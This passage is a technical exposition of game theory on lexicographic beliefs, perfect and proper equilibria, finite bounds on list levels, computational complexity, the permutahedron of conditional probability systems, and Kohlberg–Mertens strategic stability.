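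Forward induction depends on what each player thinks the other might believe, as well as on their confidence in each other's rationality. Catonini and De Vito interpret a model with fewer beliefs as a context, such as a convention or a shared history, that rules out some beliefs. In the outside-option game, their conditions can then lead to any of three outcomes: L with l, Out with r, or Out with either l or r. If player 2 considers only types of player 1 who expect r, L is no more rational than R for any of them, so the argument for putting L first fails.

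### Beliefs that an experimenter can elicit

Siniscalchi's structural rationality avoids the question of which complete list a player should hold, because it starts only from the player's conditional beliefs, including those held after a surprise. He proves that a strategy is structurally rational unless some mixed strategy eventually does better along every sequence of distributions that approximates those beliefs.

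Siniscalchi claims that this is enough to elicit beliefs at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Suppose that player 1 plans to choose Out, and an experimenter wants to know what he thinks player 2 would do if he entered. A bet on her actual move gives him no incentive, because his own choice prevents her from moving. Siniscalchi's experiment settles the bet by her reported strategy instead:

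1. Every player reports a strategy and chooses between a bet on the others' reports and a fixed payment. Both apply only if the others' reported strategies allow a given information set.
2. The experimenter selects one player at random, who plays the game while the experimenter carries out the others' reported strategies. Everyone else receives a fixed payment.
3. The selected player receives one of three prizes with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for playing as reported.

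Structurally rational players have a strict incentive to report the strategies they intend to follow, and their bets reveal whether they give an event at least a stated conditional probability. The method thus makes beliefs about unexpected moves observable through choices, but only if the game has an information set at which the player would hold them. In the betting game, players 2 and 3 never learn whether player 1 has chosen Out. Both bets then have an expected payoff of zero under their initial beliefs, so structural rationality allows either one, and their choices need not reveal how they order L and R.

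## How many levels are needed

Because repeated levels can matter in a game with several opponents, the number of strategies no longer limits the length of a player's list. To prove with lists that an equilibrium is perfect, one needs to know how long the lists must be and how many levels of the joint list to check. Without these bounds, the search over lists would be infinite, like the search it replaces.

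### Two players and three

In a two-player game, two levels are enough, as the earlier proof for perfect equilibrium showed. Level 0 is the equilibrium σ, and level 1 is a fully mixed profile τ to which σ is also a best reply. Callejas, Govindan and Pahl (2021) explain this geometrically in *A finite characterization of perfect equilibria*. With one opponent, a player's payoff is linear in the opponent's mixed strategy, so σ is a best reply to every mixture (1 − t)σ + tτ. As t shrinks, these mixtures approach σ along a straight line, which the list σ, τ describes completely. The argument also covers polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

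With two opponents, expected payoffs depend on products of probabilities, and a straight line may not work. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose C or D, and each gets 1 from C and 0 from D whatever the others do. Player 3 can pass, for a payoff of 0, or take one of two bets. Each bet pays 0 if players 1 and 2 both choose C.

| | Only player 1 chooses D | Only player 2 chooses D | Both choose D |
|---|---|---|---|
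| Bet A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bet B | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If players 1 and 2 tremble towards D with probabilities x and y, bet A has an expected payoff of x − y + xy and bet B has one of y − x − 2xy. Passing is a best reply if neither payoff is positive, that is, if y − x lies between xy and 2xy. This allows y to range from about 0.111 to 0.125 when x is 0.1, and from about 0.053 to 0.056 when x is 0.05. Suitable trembles exist however small x is, so the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 choose C and player 3 passes is perfect. But these trembles form a thin, curved region. The straight line from (0.1, 0.12) to (0, 0), for example, starts inside the region but is outside it at (0.05, 0.06).

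Two-level lists fail for the same reason. Suppose players 1 and 2 both play C at level 0 and play D with probabilities a and b at level 1. At level 1 of the joint list, bet A earns (a − b)/2 and bet B earns (b − a)/2, so player 3 passes only if a = b. But if a = b, the single deviations cancel at level 2 and bet A earns a² from the double deviation, so player 3 takes bet A.

A third level fixes this. At level 1, both players give D probability 1/2. At level 2, player 1 returns to C while player 2 gives D probability 0.4. All three options now tie at levels 0 and 1 of the joint list, and at level 2 bet A earns −0.05 and bet B about −0.03, so player 3 passes. The lists of players 1 and 2 need three levels even though each player has only two strategies.

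### Govindan and Klumpp's theorem

Selten's definition of perfection refers to an infinite sequence of trembles, so checking it directly would take infinitely many steps. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe the perfect equilibria of a game, which meant that a finite test had to exist. Govindan and Klumpp found one that uses lists. They prove that there are whole numbers ℓ and K, with ℓ no larger than K, such that a profile is a perfect equilibrium if and only if each player has a list with levels 0 to K that together meet three conditions:

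- Every strategy of every player has positive probability at some level from 0 to ℓ.
- Level 0 of each player's list is that player's equilibrium strategy.
- Each player's equilibrium strategy is lexicographically optimal through level K of the product LPS for the opponents.

The numbers ℓ and K depend only on how many players there are and how many strategies each has, so the same bounds hold for all payoffs. With several opponents, the product LPS continues past level K, but the theorem does not require checking the later levels.

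The proof turns each list p₀, …, p_K into the polynomial p₀ + p₁t + … + p_Kt^K, where t is a small positive number. If we use these polynomials in place of probabilities, the payoff difference between two strategies is also a polynomial in t. Its coefficient on t^k has the same sign as the difference at level k of the product LPS. The order of a polynomial is the lowest power of t with a nonzero coefficient, so the order of a payoff difference is the first level at which the two strategies do not tie. Govindan and Klumpp also show how to convert suitable polynomials back into lists, using the rescaling described earlier for independent beliefs.

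In the betting game, the two-level lists with a = b = 1/2 give C weight 1 + t/2 and D weight t/2. Bet A then earns t²/4, a polynomial of order 2. A check of only levels 0 and 1 would miss this advantage.

### How long a bad equilibrium can pass the test

An equilibrium that is not perfect may use a strategy that ties with the alternatives for many levels. This happens in the betting game if bet B is changed to pay 0 when both players deviate. Bet B then earns y − x, and the expected payoffs of the two bets add up to xy. At least one bet is therefore profitable whenever both players tremble, so passing is never perfect. Yet the two-level lists with a = b = 1/2 leave player 3 indifferent at levels 0 and 1. If both players first give D positive probability at level 5, with the same probability for each, the tie lasts through level 9.

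The two payoffs add up to xy, so the better bet earns at least xy/2, which is at least half the square of the smaller tremble. If both trembles have order 5 or less in t, the better bet's payoff has order 10 or less, so one of the bets must win by level 10.

Łojasiewicz's inequality, a theorem about functions defined by polynomials, generalises this calculation. Suppose a profile σ is not perfect. For profiles close to σ, let f be the largest amount that any player could gain by deviating from σ, and let g be the smallest probability of any strategy. Then f can be zero only where g is zero, so by the inequality there are a whole number m and a constant c such that g^m is at most cf. In the example, m and c are both 2. If every strategy has appeared by level ℓ, g has order at most ℓ, so f has order at most mℓ. A profitable deviation must therefore appear in the lists by level mℓ, which is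 why Govindan and Klumpp set K = mℓ.

This exponent could vary from one game to the next. Dividing all pairs of a game and an equilibrium into finitely many regions, each with the same geometry throughout, and taking the largest exponent gives a single value.

For the converse, Govindan and Klumpp start from a perfect equilibrium and its sequence of trembles. The curve selection lemma, another result from the geometry of polynomials, lets them replace the sequence with a single smooth curve that leads to the equilibrium. The equilibrium remains a best reply along this curve. Each strategy's probability along the curve is a power series in t, and they again find one bound, ℓ, on the orders of these series for all games of the same size. They cut each series off after t^K, which doesn't affect any payoff comparison through level K, and convert the resulting polynomials into lists.

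### An explicit bound

Govindan and Klumpp called their result "only essentially finite" because they had no formula for ℓ or K. Callejas and colleagues give one, using newer results on two tools in the proof. Krzysztof Kurdyka and Stanisław Spodzieja bounded the exponent in Łojasiewicz's inequality, and Saugata Basu and Marie-Françoise Roy proved a quantitative version of the curve selection lemma.

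The formula starts from κ, the total number of pure strategies of all players, and d, the number of players minus one. The other letters in the table are intermediate quantities, and M bounds the exponent. The last two columns show the formula evaluated for a game where three players have two strategies each and for the betting game, where player 3 has three strategies.

| Quantity | Formula | Two strategies each | Betting game |
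|---|---|---|---|
| κ | – | 6 | 7 |
| d | – | 2 | 2 |
| Z | (2d + 6)(2d + 5)^(κ − 1) | 590,490 | 5,314,410 |
| Y | 5(κ(2d + 4) + 2)Z | 147,622,500 | 1,541,178,900 |
| M | d(6d − 3)^(2κ − 1) | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10¹² |
| ℓ | 2d(ZY)²(1 + Z) | 1.8 × 10³⁴ | 1.4 × 10³⁹ |
| K | Mℓ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁵¹ |

The formula gives an upper bound of about 10⁵² levels for the betting game, but three are enough to show that passing is perfect. Callejas and colleagues call the bounds "enormously high" and expect that others can improve them. The two geometric results cover arbitrary polynomials, whereas a player's expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy separately.

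A particular list may also need far less checking. If all its strategies have appeared by level 1, the theorem requires a check only through level M. Later levels also cannot change the ranking once the equilibrium strategy has strictly beaten every alternative, which happens at level 2 in the betting game. The large bound therefore matters only for alternatives that continue to tie.

### A check that ends but may not be fast

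With an explicit K, a profile is perfect exactly when a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities in the probabilities in the players' lists has a solution. Algorithms can decide whether any such system has a solution in finitely many steps. This was not true of the conditions that Blume and colleagues stated, because nobody had a finite test for strong independence.

With two players, a computer can check perfection quickly, since it only has to test by linear programming whether each strategy is admissible. With three, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. A better formula for K could not remove this difficulty. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and colleagues proved the hardness result for general games in 2010. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium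 Refinements in Potential Games*, show that it holds even for pure-strategy profiles in games where the three players always receive the same payoff.

Finding a perfect equilibrium can be easier than checking one. In the same three-player games, if the payoffs are given as a complete table, a computer can give every strategy a small symbolic tremble and choose the profile with the highest resulting payoff. This quickly finds one perfect equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether a given profile is perfect. Anagnostides and colleagues compare this to the halting problem, where writing a program that halts is trivial but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does.

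For larger games, Anagnostides and colleagues apply lexicographic comparison to potential games, in which one function records every player's gain from changing strategy. Players take turns switching to better strategies, and the computer stores each payoff as a polynomial in the tremble ε. It compares two payoffs coefficient by coefficient, starting with the constant term, just as a player with an LPS compares strategies level by level. They use this method to prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium in these games belongs to the same complexity class as finding a pure Nash equilibrium.

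Setting ε to a small number would be less reliable. For every n, there is a potential game with 4n + 1 players and two actions each that has a misleading equilibrium when every action must have probability at least ε, for any ε from 1/2^(2^n) to 1/2. In this equilibrium, some action's probability differs by at least 1/2 from its value in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the 41-player game, this happens even when ε is 10⁻³⁰⁰.

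Two-player games are easier to handle. Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, show that a computer can replace the symbolic tremble with a suitably small number, using only modest extra computation. They use this to prove that finding an extensive-form perfect equilibrium is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Levels for proper equilibrium

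Two levels are not generally enough for proper equilibrium, even with two players, because a strategy that is worse than another must first appear at a later level. Suppose a player in a game tree makes d separate yes-or-no decisions, and saying "yes" lowers the player's payoff by 1 at the first, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. The player has 2^d pure strategies, and no two give the same payoff. If the opponent's beliefs respect these preferences, each strategy must first appear at a different level, so 30 decisions require more than a billion levels.

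The usual construction sorts all the pure strategies from best to worst by payoff and gives each one a higher power of ε than the one before. Computing the resulting behaviour is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a knapsack problem. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* shows that a computer can avoid this computation by sorting the d decisions instead. It gives "yes" probability ε at the decision where "yes" lowers the payoff least, ε² at the next, and so on. The paper proves that some distribution over all 2^d strategies, which need not be written down, has these probabilities and also makes worse strategies much rarer than better ones.

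A similar argument works for general game trees, where the computer compares sequences of a player's own actions by the best payoff still available after each sequence. Finding a proper equilibrium of an extensive-form game therefore has the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium. But in polytope games, where linear inequalities describe each player's strategies, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even for two players with identical payoffs.

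Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently developed a related comparison of action sequences and built practical algorithms on it. The algorithms start with an artificial game whose payoffs include a logarithmic or entropy term. As that term shrinks to zero, they follow a smooth path of equilibria to a proper equilibrium of the original game. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, and the method works for any number of players.

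### Infinitely many states

All these results, like the earlier translations between lists and trembles, assume finitely many strategies. Full support fails if a player can choose any number in an interval, such as a price. A probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many individual numbers, so no finite list of distributions covers the interval.

Halpern allows infinitely many levels and numbers them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Some of these infinite lists of probability measures have no finite equivalent. For example, if 0 is infinitely more likely than 1, 1 than 2, and so on, each number needs its own level. Halpern proves that a list never needs more levels than there are events to which it assigns probabilities.

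No LPS, however long, can represent the reverse order, in which each whole number is infinitely more likely than every smaller one. A CPS can represent this belief by assigning probability 1 to the largest number in any finite set it conditions on. In an LPS, the level where 1 first appears would have to come before the level where 0 first appears, the level for 2 before that, and so on without end. This is impossible because every set of levels in a list has an earliest member.

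This belief gives each number probability zero but all the numbers together probability one, so it is not countably additive. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that CPSs and a class of LPSs again match one to one when beliefs are countably additive, but the match requires weakening the condition that levels have disjoint supports. In Halpern's example, level 0 is a uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and each number then has its own level. Level 0 gives each number probability zero, but every set it gives probability one overlaps with the supports of later levels.

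On infinite sets, infinitesimal probabilities can also represent beliefs that no LPS can, as the earlier example of a randomly drawn number showed. Halpern points out that infinite sets matter even for finite games, because models of what players believe about each other's beliefs usually contain infinitely many types.

### Games with infinitely many actions

Approximating an infinite game with finite ones and applying the finite theory to each can go wrong. Myerson and Reny (2017) give an example in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, a draft of work they published in 2020. Nature chooses state 1 with probability 1/4 and state 2 otherwise. Without seeing the state, player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees x in state 1 and x² in state 2, then guesses the state. Player 2 wants to guess correctly, while player 1 wants her to guess state 1.

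Suppose player 1 can choose only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If player 2 sees 0.75, she knows the state is 1, because in state 2 he could produce that signal only by choosing the square root of 0.75, which is not on the grid. By choosing 0.75, he therefore gets her to guess 1 with probability 1/4. His equilibrium payoff is 1/4 on every finite grid that includes a number between 0 and 1, however fine the grid is. In the infinite game, he could choose the square root of 0.75, and state 2 has probability 3/4, so seeing 0.75 no longer tells her that the state is 1. Myerson and Reny show that his payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the infinite game is 0.

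They therefore work with the infinite game itself. Since no single perturbation can give uncountably many signals positive probability, they use a different perturbation for each finite set of signals. They also perturb nature's moves, because otherwise players would always attribute a surprise to another player's deviation if they could, and never to a chance event of probability zero. At each stage, players need only be within ε of optimal play, and the solution is the limit as ε goes to zero. Such a solution exists in a large class of games, but it can include weakly dominated strategies, which players with full-support LPSs never use.

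The limit may not correspond to any strategies. Players can coordinate by reacting to tiny details of an earlier move, and their actions can remain correlated in the limit, where those details have vanished. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) traces such problems to information that changes abruptly. In one of its examples, Bob chooses 0 or 1 while Ann chooses how much to pay, from 0 to 1. Ann then sees the product of the two numbers and tries to match Bob's choice, while he tries to prevent a match. This game has no Nash equilibrium. Any positive payment reveals Bob's choice, so Ann always prefers a smaller positive payment, but a payment of zero reveals nothing.

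Greinecker and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that players receive noisy signals whose probabilities vary continuously with earlier actions. It is then enough to test behaviour with strategies that give positive probability to every open set of actions, rather than to every action. They define a sequential equilibrium as a limit of strategy profiles that pass increasingly strict versions of this test. Such equilibria exist in every game in their class, consist of actual strategies, and agree with Kreps and Wilson's definition in standard finite games. The noise assumption excludes games in which one player perfectly observes another's choice from a continuum, such as a price. Both approaches define equilibrium through limits of perturbed strategies, without lexicographic lists.

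## The space of lexicographic beliefs

A theory of stable equilibria needs a notion of closeness between beliefs, even when every player has finitely many strategies. Such a theory identifies which equilibria survive small changes in the trembles, and it selects closed, connected sets of equilibria. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and a connected set cannot be split into two separate closed pieces. Applying these ideas to beliefs requires a topology, which determines which sequences of beliefs converge and to what limits.

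Stability proofs also use fixed-point theorems. The best known is Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The theorem also holds for any space that we can deform continuously into a ball and back, such as a solid triangle or cube. Topologists call all these spaces balls.

The ordinary probability distributions on Out, L and R form a triangle, so Brouwer's theorem applies. But at the corner where Out is certain, the distribution does not specify μ, the belief that player 2's reply depends on.

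### The hexagon of conditional beliefs

CPSs do contain μ. In *The space of conditional systems is a ball* (1989), Andrew McLennan proved that the CPSs on a finite set form a ball. For three states, we can build this ball from the triangle.

Inside the triangle, all three states have positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives every conditional belief. On the side between L and R, Out has probability zero, but the conditional beliefs are still determined. Given {Out, L}, for example, the player must believe L. At the corner where Out is certain, a CPS must also specify μ, the probability of L given {L, R}, which can be any number from 0 to 1. This corner therefore corresponds to an edge of CPSs, as does each of the other two. If we replace each corner with its edge and keep the three original sides, the triangle becomes a hexagon.

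*Conditional Probabilities and Permutahedron* (Matúš, 2003) gives coordinates that show the new edges join the triangle continuously. Each state's coordinate is the sum of its probabilities in pairwise comparisons with the other states. For example, L's coordinate is P(L|{Out, L}) + P(L|{L, R}).

| CPS | Out | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Out and L equally likely, then R | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
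| Out, then L with probability μ | 2 | μ | 1 − μ |
| Out, then L, then R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Out, then R, then L | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The coordinates always add up to 3, so the points lie in a plane. The hexagon's six corners are the six orderings of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, one for each strict ranking of the states. The beliefs that support Out lie on the edge from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 0). Along this edge, Player 2's best reply switches from r to l at μ = 3/4.

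Trembles that converge to the same point in the triangle can now converge to different points in the hexagon. The distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has coordinates near (1.98, 0.51, 0.51), which approach (2, 0.5, 0.5) as the equal trembles shrink. The distribution (0.89, 0.01, 0.1), from the earlier sequence in which R is the more frequent mistake, has coordinates near (1.89, 0.10, 1.01), and that sequence approaches (2, 0, 1). Matúš shows that every CPS is the limit of distributions with full support, so the hexagon contains only these distributions and the limits of trembles.

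For n states, the same formula maps the CPSs one to one onto the permutahedron, the smallest convex set that contains every ordering of the numbers 0 to n − 1. The map and its inverse are continuous. *A Pleasant Homeomorphism for Conditional Probability Systems* also gives a map onto this set. Vieille (1996), in *Conditional Systems Revisited*, represents the space differently and uses this to shorten the proofs of several known results.

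Each face of the permutahedron corresponds to a way of dividing the states into successive levels with disjoint supports. With four states, the permutahedron is a solid with 24 corners, eight hexagonal faces and six square ones. A face is hexagonal if one state comes before or after the other three, because the CPSs on those three states form a hexagon. It is square if two states come before the other two, because the odds within each pair can vary independently.

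Matúš also shows that the comparisons between pairs of states determine the whole CPS. For three states, let x be the probability of L given {L, Out}, y that of R given {R, L}, and z that of Out given {Out, R}. Multiplying the odds around this cycle gives

xyz = (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

The solutions form a surface inside a cube. Matúš describes this surface as a twisted hexagon. It contains six of the cube's eight corners. The other two would represent circular rankings, such as L above Out, R above L and Out above R.

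### The beliefs that matter in a game tree

A full CPS specifies a belief for every nonempty event, including many that no player could learn. *Relations among conditional probabilities* (2008) extends Matúš's theorem to any collection of conditioning events, and obtains a generalised version of the permutahedron. In the outside-option game, player 2 needs a belief before play begins and another given {L, R}. With only these two events, an edge still replaces the corner at Out, but the corners at L and R remain points, so the hexagon becomes a four-sided figure.

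Larger trees raise the same problem, and the players' trembles must also be independent. Govindan and Wilson describe McLennan's result for games as using all CPSs on profiles of pure strategies, with a separate agent at each information set. Such a CPS compares many profiles whose relative likelihood doesn't affect any player's decision. McLennan remarked that the consistent beliefs alone would also form a ball, but that a formal proof would take much work. His other 1989 paper on the subject is *Consistent conditional systems in noncooperative game theory*.

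Govindan and Wilson prove a weaker property that is enough for their purposes. They describe each player's strategy by the probabilities of the player's "last actions", those after which, on some path, the player does not move again. The probability of a last action is the probability that the player's strategy chooses it and all the player's earlier actions on the way to it. For every fully mixed profile, they record two kinds of ratio:

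- For any two last actions with probabilities a and b, whether they belong to the same player or not, they record a/(a + b).
- For any two endpoints that follow the same information set, they record the same ratio, with a and b now the products of the probabilities of the opponents' and nature's moves on the two paths.

They then add all the limits of these profiles and ratios. The ratios between endpoints give the player who moves at the information set a belief about where play is and how the opponents will continue. The ratios between last actions measure how quickly the actions' probabilities vanish relative to each other. For Out, L and R, these ratios are the pairwise comparisons that produced the twisted hexagon.

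The proof requires the boundary of this space to have a regular structure. Govindan and Wilson divide the boundary into pieces according to which ratios equal 0, which equal 1 and which lie strictly between. Let d be the dimension of the space of strategies. They prove that every piece is a smooth set without edges of its own, and that it lies in the closure of a piece of dimension d − 1. Every piece of dimension d − 2 lies in the closure of exactly two pieces of dimension d − 1. In the hexagon, where d is 2, exactly two sides meet at each corner. In higher dimensions, each sheet of the boundary shares each of its edges with exactly one other sheet.

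### Limits of lists

CPSs discard the later levels that break ties before any surprise has occurred. Govindan and Wilson therefore consider CPSs inadequate for a theory of all finite games, although they are enough for generic ones. But it is unclear how to define a suitable space of LPSs. Govindan and Wilson ask whether LPSs should have finitely or infinitely many levels, and which topology the space should have.

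The simplest choice is to compare lists level by level, so two lists of the same length are close if their distributions are close at every level. Catonini and De Vito treat lists of different lengths as separate parts of the space. The result is a Polish space, meaning it has a countable dense subset and a distance under which any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges. This is convenient for models of beliefs about beliefs. But the space is not connected, because a sequence of two-level lists can never converge to a three-level list.

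A sequence of lexicographic beliefs with full support can converge to one without it. Suppose player 2 is certain of Out at level 0 and has the distribution (0, 1 − e, e) at level 1. For every positive e, her list has full support, so she rejects a bet that loses 1 if player 1 chooses R and pays nothing otherwise. As e goes to zero, the list converges to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), which gives R probability zero at both levels. She is then indifferent between betting and not betting, even though not betting weakly dominates betting.

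The hexagon gives a better limit. The CPS for each of these lists has coordinates (2, 1 − e, e), which converge to (2, 1, 0) as e goes to 0. This is the corner for Out, then L, then R. Likewise, for any two given acts, player 2 ranks them as she would under the three-level list once e is small enough. The limit therefore needs an additional level, which level-by-level convergence cannot add.

Equivalent lists cause a different problem. For any two different distributions p and q, and any e between 0 and 1, the list

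p, (1 − e)p + eq

represents the same preferences as p, q. As e goes to zero, however, it converges to p, p, which ignores q. We might try to avoid redundant lists by treating all equivalent lists as a single point. But then every open set that contains the preferences of p alone also contains those of p, q, for every q. A sequence that stays at the second preference forever would converge to the first.

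We also cannot measure the distance between two preferences by the smallest distance between lists that represent them. In the outside-option game, player 2 chooses l if her list is (1, 0, 0), (1 − e, e, 0), and r if it is (1, 0, 0), (1 − e, 0, e). Changing e doesn't change the preferences that either list represents, as long as e stays positive. The lists differ only by e in two entries at level 1, and e can be arbitrarily small, so the distance between these two opposite preferences would be zero.

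The dimension of the space also grows with the number of levels. A distribution on n states has n − 1 free numbers, so lists with one, two and three levels on three states form spaces of dimension 2, 4 and 6. The corresponding CPSs always form a two-dimensional hexagon. Removing redundancy only partly solves this problem. Counting levels from 0, we can add combinations of the k earlier levels to level k without changing preferences, so only n − 1 − k of its dimensions matter. A three-level list on three states without redundant levels therefore has 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 relevant dimensions. In general, a list of n such levels on n states has n(n − 1)/2 relevant dimensions. Govindan and Wilson's argument, by contrast, relates strategies to a space of beliefs and strategies with the same dimension.

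When a player has several opponents, we cannot remove all the redundant levels from that player's list, because these levels carry information about the relative speeds of trembles. In the betting game that illustrates the bounds on the number of levels, each additional level adds four dimensions to the space, one for player 1, one for player 2 and two for player 3. At the explicit bound of about 7 × 10⁵¹ levels, the space would have about 3 × 10⁵² dimensions.

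### Possible repairs

Fixing the length of every list solves part of the problem. All lists with exactly K + 1 levels on a given set of states form a product of simplices (triangles and their counterparts in other dimensions), which is topologically a ball. We can make the set of full-support lists closed by requiring each state's probabilities to add up to at least some small δ > 0 across the levels. But this excludes some preferences. For example, with two levels, player 2 could not be certain of Out and then give R a conditional probability below δ.

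More seriously, a lexicographically optimal choice need not remain optimal when beliefs converge. Suppose a player can bet 1 on either of two states, a and b, and has the list (1/2 + e, 1/2 − e), (0, 1). For every positive e, the bet on a is better at level 0, so the player chooses it. When e = 0, the bets tie at level 0 and the bet on b is better at level 1, so the player chooses b. The usual proof that Nash equilibria exist uses Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem, which requires optimal choices to remain optimal in the limit. Fixed-length lists form a ball, but the best replies to them don't meet this requirement.

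CPSs avoid this problem if players use only their belief at each information set. Expected payoffs there vary continuously with the conditional probabilities, so a choice that is optimal along a convergent sequence of CPSs is still optimal in the limit. This is the main advantage of requiring disjoint supports, provided that convergence is defined by the hexagon's topology instead of level by level. But the requirement excludes beliefs such as the two-level list in Halpern's two-state example, where level 1 breaks a tie that remains under the CPS.

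Govindan and Klumpp replace lists with polynomials in a small positive number t, which preserve more information, including the relative speeds of the players' trembles. But the best reply still jumps. In the example with two bets, the payoff from betting on a minus the payoff from betting on b is a positive multiple of 2e − t. The bet on a is therefore better only when t is below 2e, and that range vanishes as e goes to zero. Using the same small value of t for every list would keep optimal choices optimal in the limit. But each list would then be an ordinary probability distribution, in which a sufficiently large payoff at level 1 could outweigh a small one at level 0. Allowing polynomials of every degree would also make the space infinite-dimensional.

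Another approach defines convergence by the choices the beliefs produce. A sequence of preferences converges if, for any two acts, it eventually ranks them as the limit does. This gives the right limit in the earlier example, namely Out, then L, then R. It also preserves small advantages. As e falls to zero, the one-level list (1/2 + e, 1/2 − e) converges to (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0), which still favours a.

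Under this definition, however, the space is no longer connected. The preferences that rank the bet on *a* strictly above the bet on *b* form a closed set, and the remaining preferences also form a closed set. We therefore cannot move continuously from a belief in which *a* has probability 1/4 to one in which it has probability 3/4. The space splits in the same way for every pair of acts that some preferences rank one way and others rank the opposite way.

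### One list for each preference

Choosing a single list to represent each preference would remove the redundancy without combining different lists into one point. *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* (Lee, 2012) and its published version, *A space of lexicographic preferences* (Lee, 2016), take this approach. Both concern beliefs about beliefs, where redundant lists can make disjoint supports meaningless.

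In one of Lee's examples, the states are 1, 1′, 2 and 3, but 1 and 1′ describe the same possibility. At level 0, states 1 and 3 each have probability 1/2, and at level 1, states 1′ and 2 each have probability 1/2. The supports are formally disjoint, but level 1 is not a belief only about possibilities that level 0 excluded, because 1′ is the same possibility as 1. This problem is unavoidable if the states include another player's LPS, because uncountably many LPSs can represent that player's preferences.

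Lee first removes the redundant levels. For example, the list

ν, ν, 0.8ν + 0.2μ, μ,

where ν and μ are different distributions, reduces to ν, 0.8ν + 0.2μ. The reduced list has the shortest possible length, but it is still equivalent to many others, including ν, μ.

The second step selects one list from each class of equivalent lists of minimal length. With finitely many states, a theorist could make this selection with a convenient formula, but this is much harder when the states include other people's beliefs. Lee uses a theorem from descriptive set theory, which studies how complicated a set or function must be. The theorem guarantees a well-behaved selection if each equivalence class is a countable intersection of open sets and if, for each basic open set, the lists equivalent to at least one of its members form a sufficiently simple set.

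The selected lists form a Polish space in which every lexicographic preference appears exactly once. Lee also obtains a Borel measurable function that sends each list to its representative. Borel measurability is weaker than continuity, but it still lets theorists assign probabilities to sets of preferences. They can then construct beliefs about other players' preferences, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on, without introducing duplicates.

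Lee notes that the step that removes redundant levels is not continuous. In fact, no method of choosing representatives can be continuous under level-by-level convergence. Such a method would have to give the lists (p, (1 − e)p + eq) the same representative for every positive e. By continuity, it would also give that representative to their limit as e goes to 0, (p, p), which represents different preferences. Lee's space is also disconnected, because lists of different minimal lengths belong to separate parts of it. The space provides a foundation for probability theory on lexicographic preferences, but a fixed-point argument for stability would need a connected space.

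## Lexicographic beliefs and strategic stability

Perfect, proper and quasi-perfect equilibrium each express one idea about rational play, and theorists proposed them one at a time. A theory of stability starts from the other end. It lists the properties that a solution of any game should have, then looks for a definition that delivers all of them. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, began this programme by asking which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and whether every game has one. Their main demands were:

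- **Existence:** Every finite game has a solution.
- **Admissibility:** No player uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- **Invariance:** Adding a redundant strategy, one that merely duplicates a mixture of existing strategies, does not change the solution.
- **Backward induction:** A solution contains a sequential equilibrium of every game tree with the given normal form.
- **Iterated dominance:** A solution still contains a solution of the smaller game after we delete a weakly dominated strategy.

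A definition that met these demands would let an economist reject an equilibrium without defending any particular account of players' mistakes. Kohlberg and Mertens thought the demands should follow from axioms about individual decisions but did not feel ready to state them.

### Why a solution must be a set

No single equilibrium can meet all these demands in the following game.

| | Left | Right |
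|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top always gives player 1 the most, so he plays it in every equilibrium, and any strategy is then a best response for player 2. If we delete Bottom, Left weakly dominates Right, and (Top, Left) is the only admissible equilibrium. If we delete Middle instead, the only admissible equilibrium is (Top, Right). By iterated dominance, a solution of the full game must contain both equilibria.

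Backward induction adds a third equilibrium. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to end the game by playing Top. If he doesn't, he chooses Middle or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left or Right. This subgame is matching pennies, so player 2 must choose Left with probability 1/2.

Invariance requires the solution to include all the other equilibria too. Suppose that player 1, after rejecting Top, can also choose a weighted coin that gives Top with probability 1/4 and Middle with probability 3/4. The coin is redundant because he could already mix this way. It earns 0.5 against Left and 1.25 against Right, more than Middle earns in either case, so his real choice is between the coin and Bottom. If q is the probability of Left, these are equally good when 0.5q + 1.25(1 − q) = q, or q = 5/7, the only value backward induction allows in the new tree. As the coin's weight on Middle goes from 1/2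 to 1, the required q goes from 1 to 1/2. Coins that mix Top and Bottom produce the values from 0 to 1/2, so the solution must contain every equilibrium of this game.

Govindan and Wilson made the same point in 2006 with a game in which two players alternate moves. With their redundant strategies, the second player's probability of stopping can take any value between 2/3 and 1.

### Surviving every tremble

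Kohlberg and Mertens called a closed set of equilibria stable if, for every sufficiently small tremble, the perturbed game has an equilibrium near the set, and if no proper closed subset has this property. They added the second condition, minimality, because the set of all equilibria trivially satisfies the first. Perfect equilibrium requires only that some sequence of trembles supports the profile.

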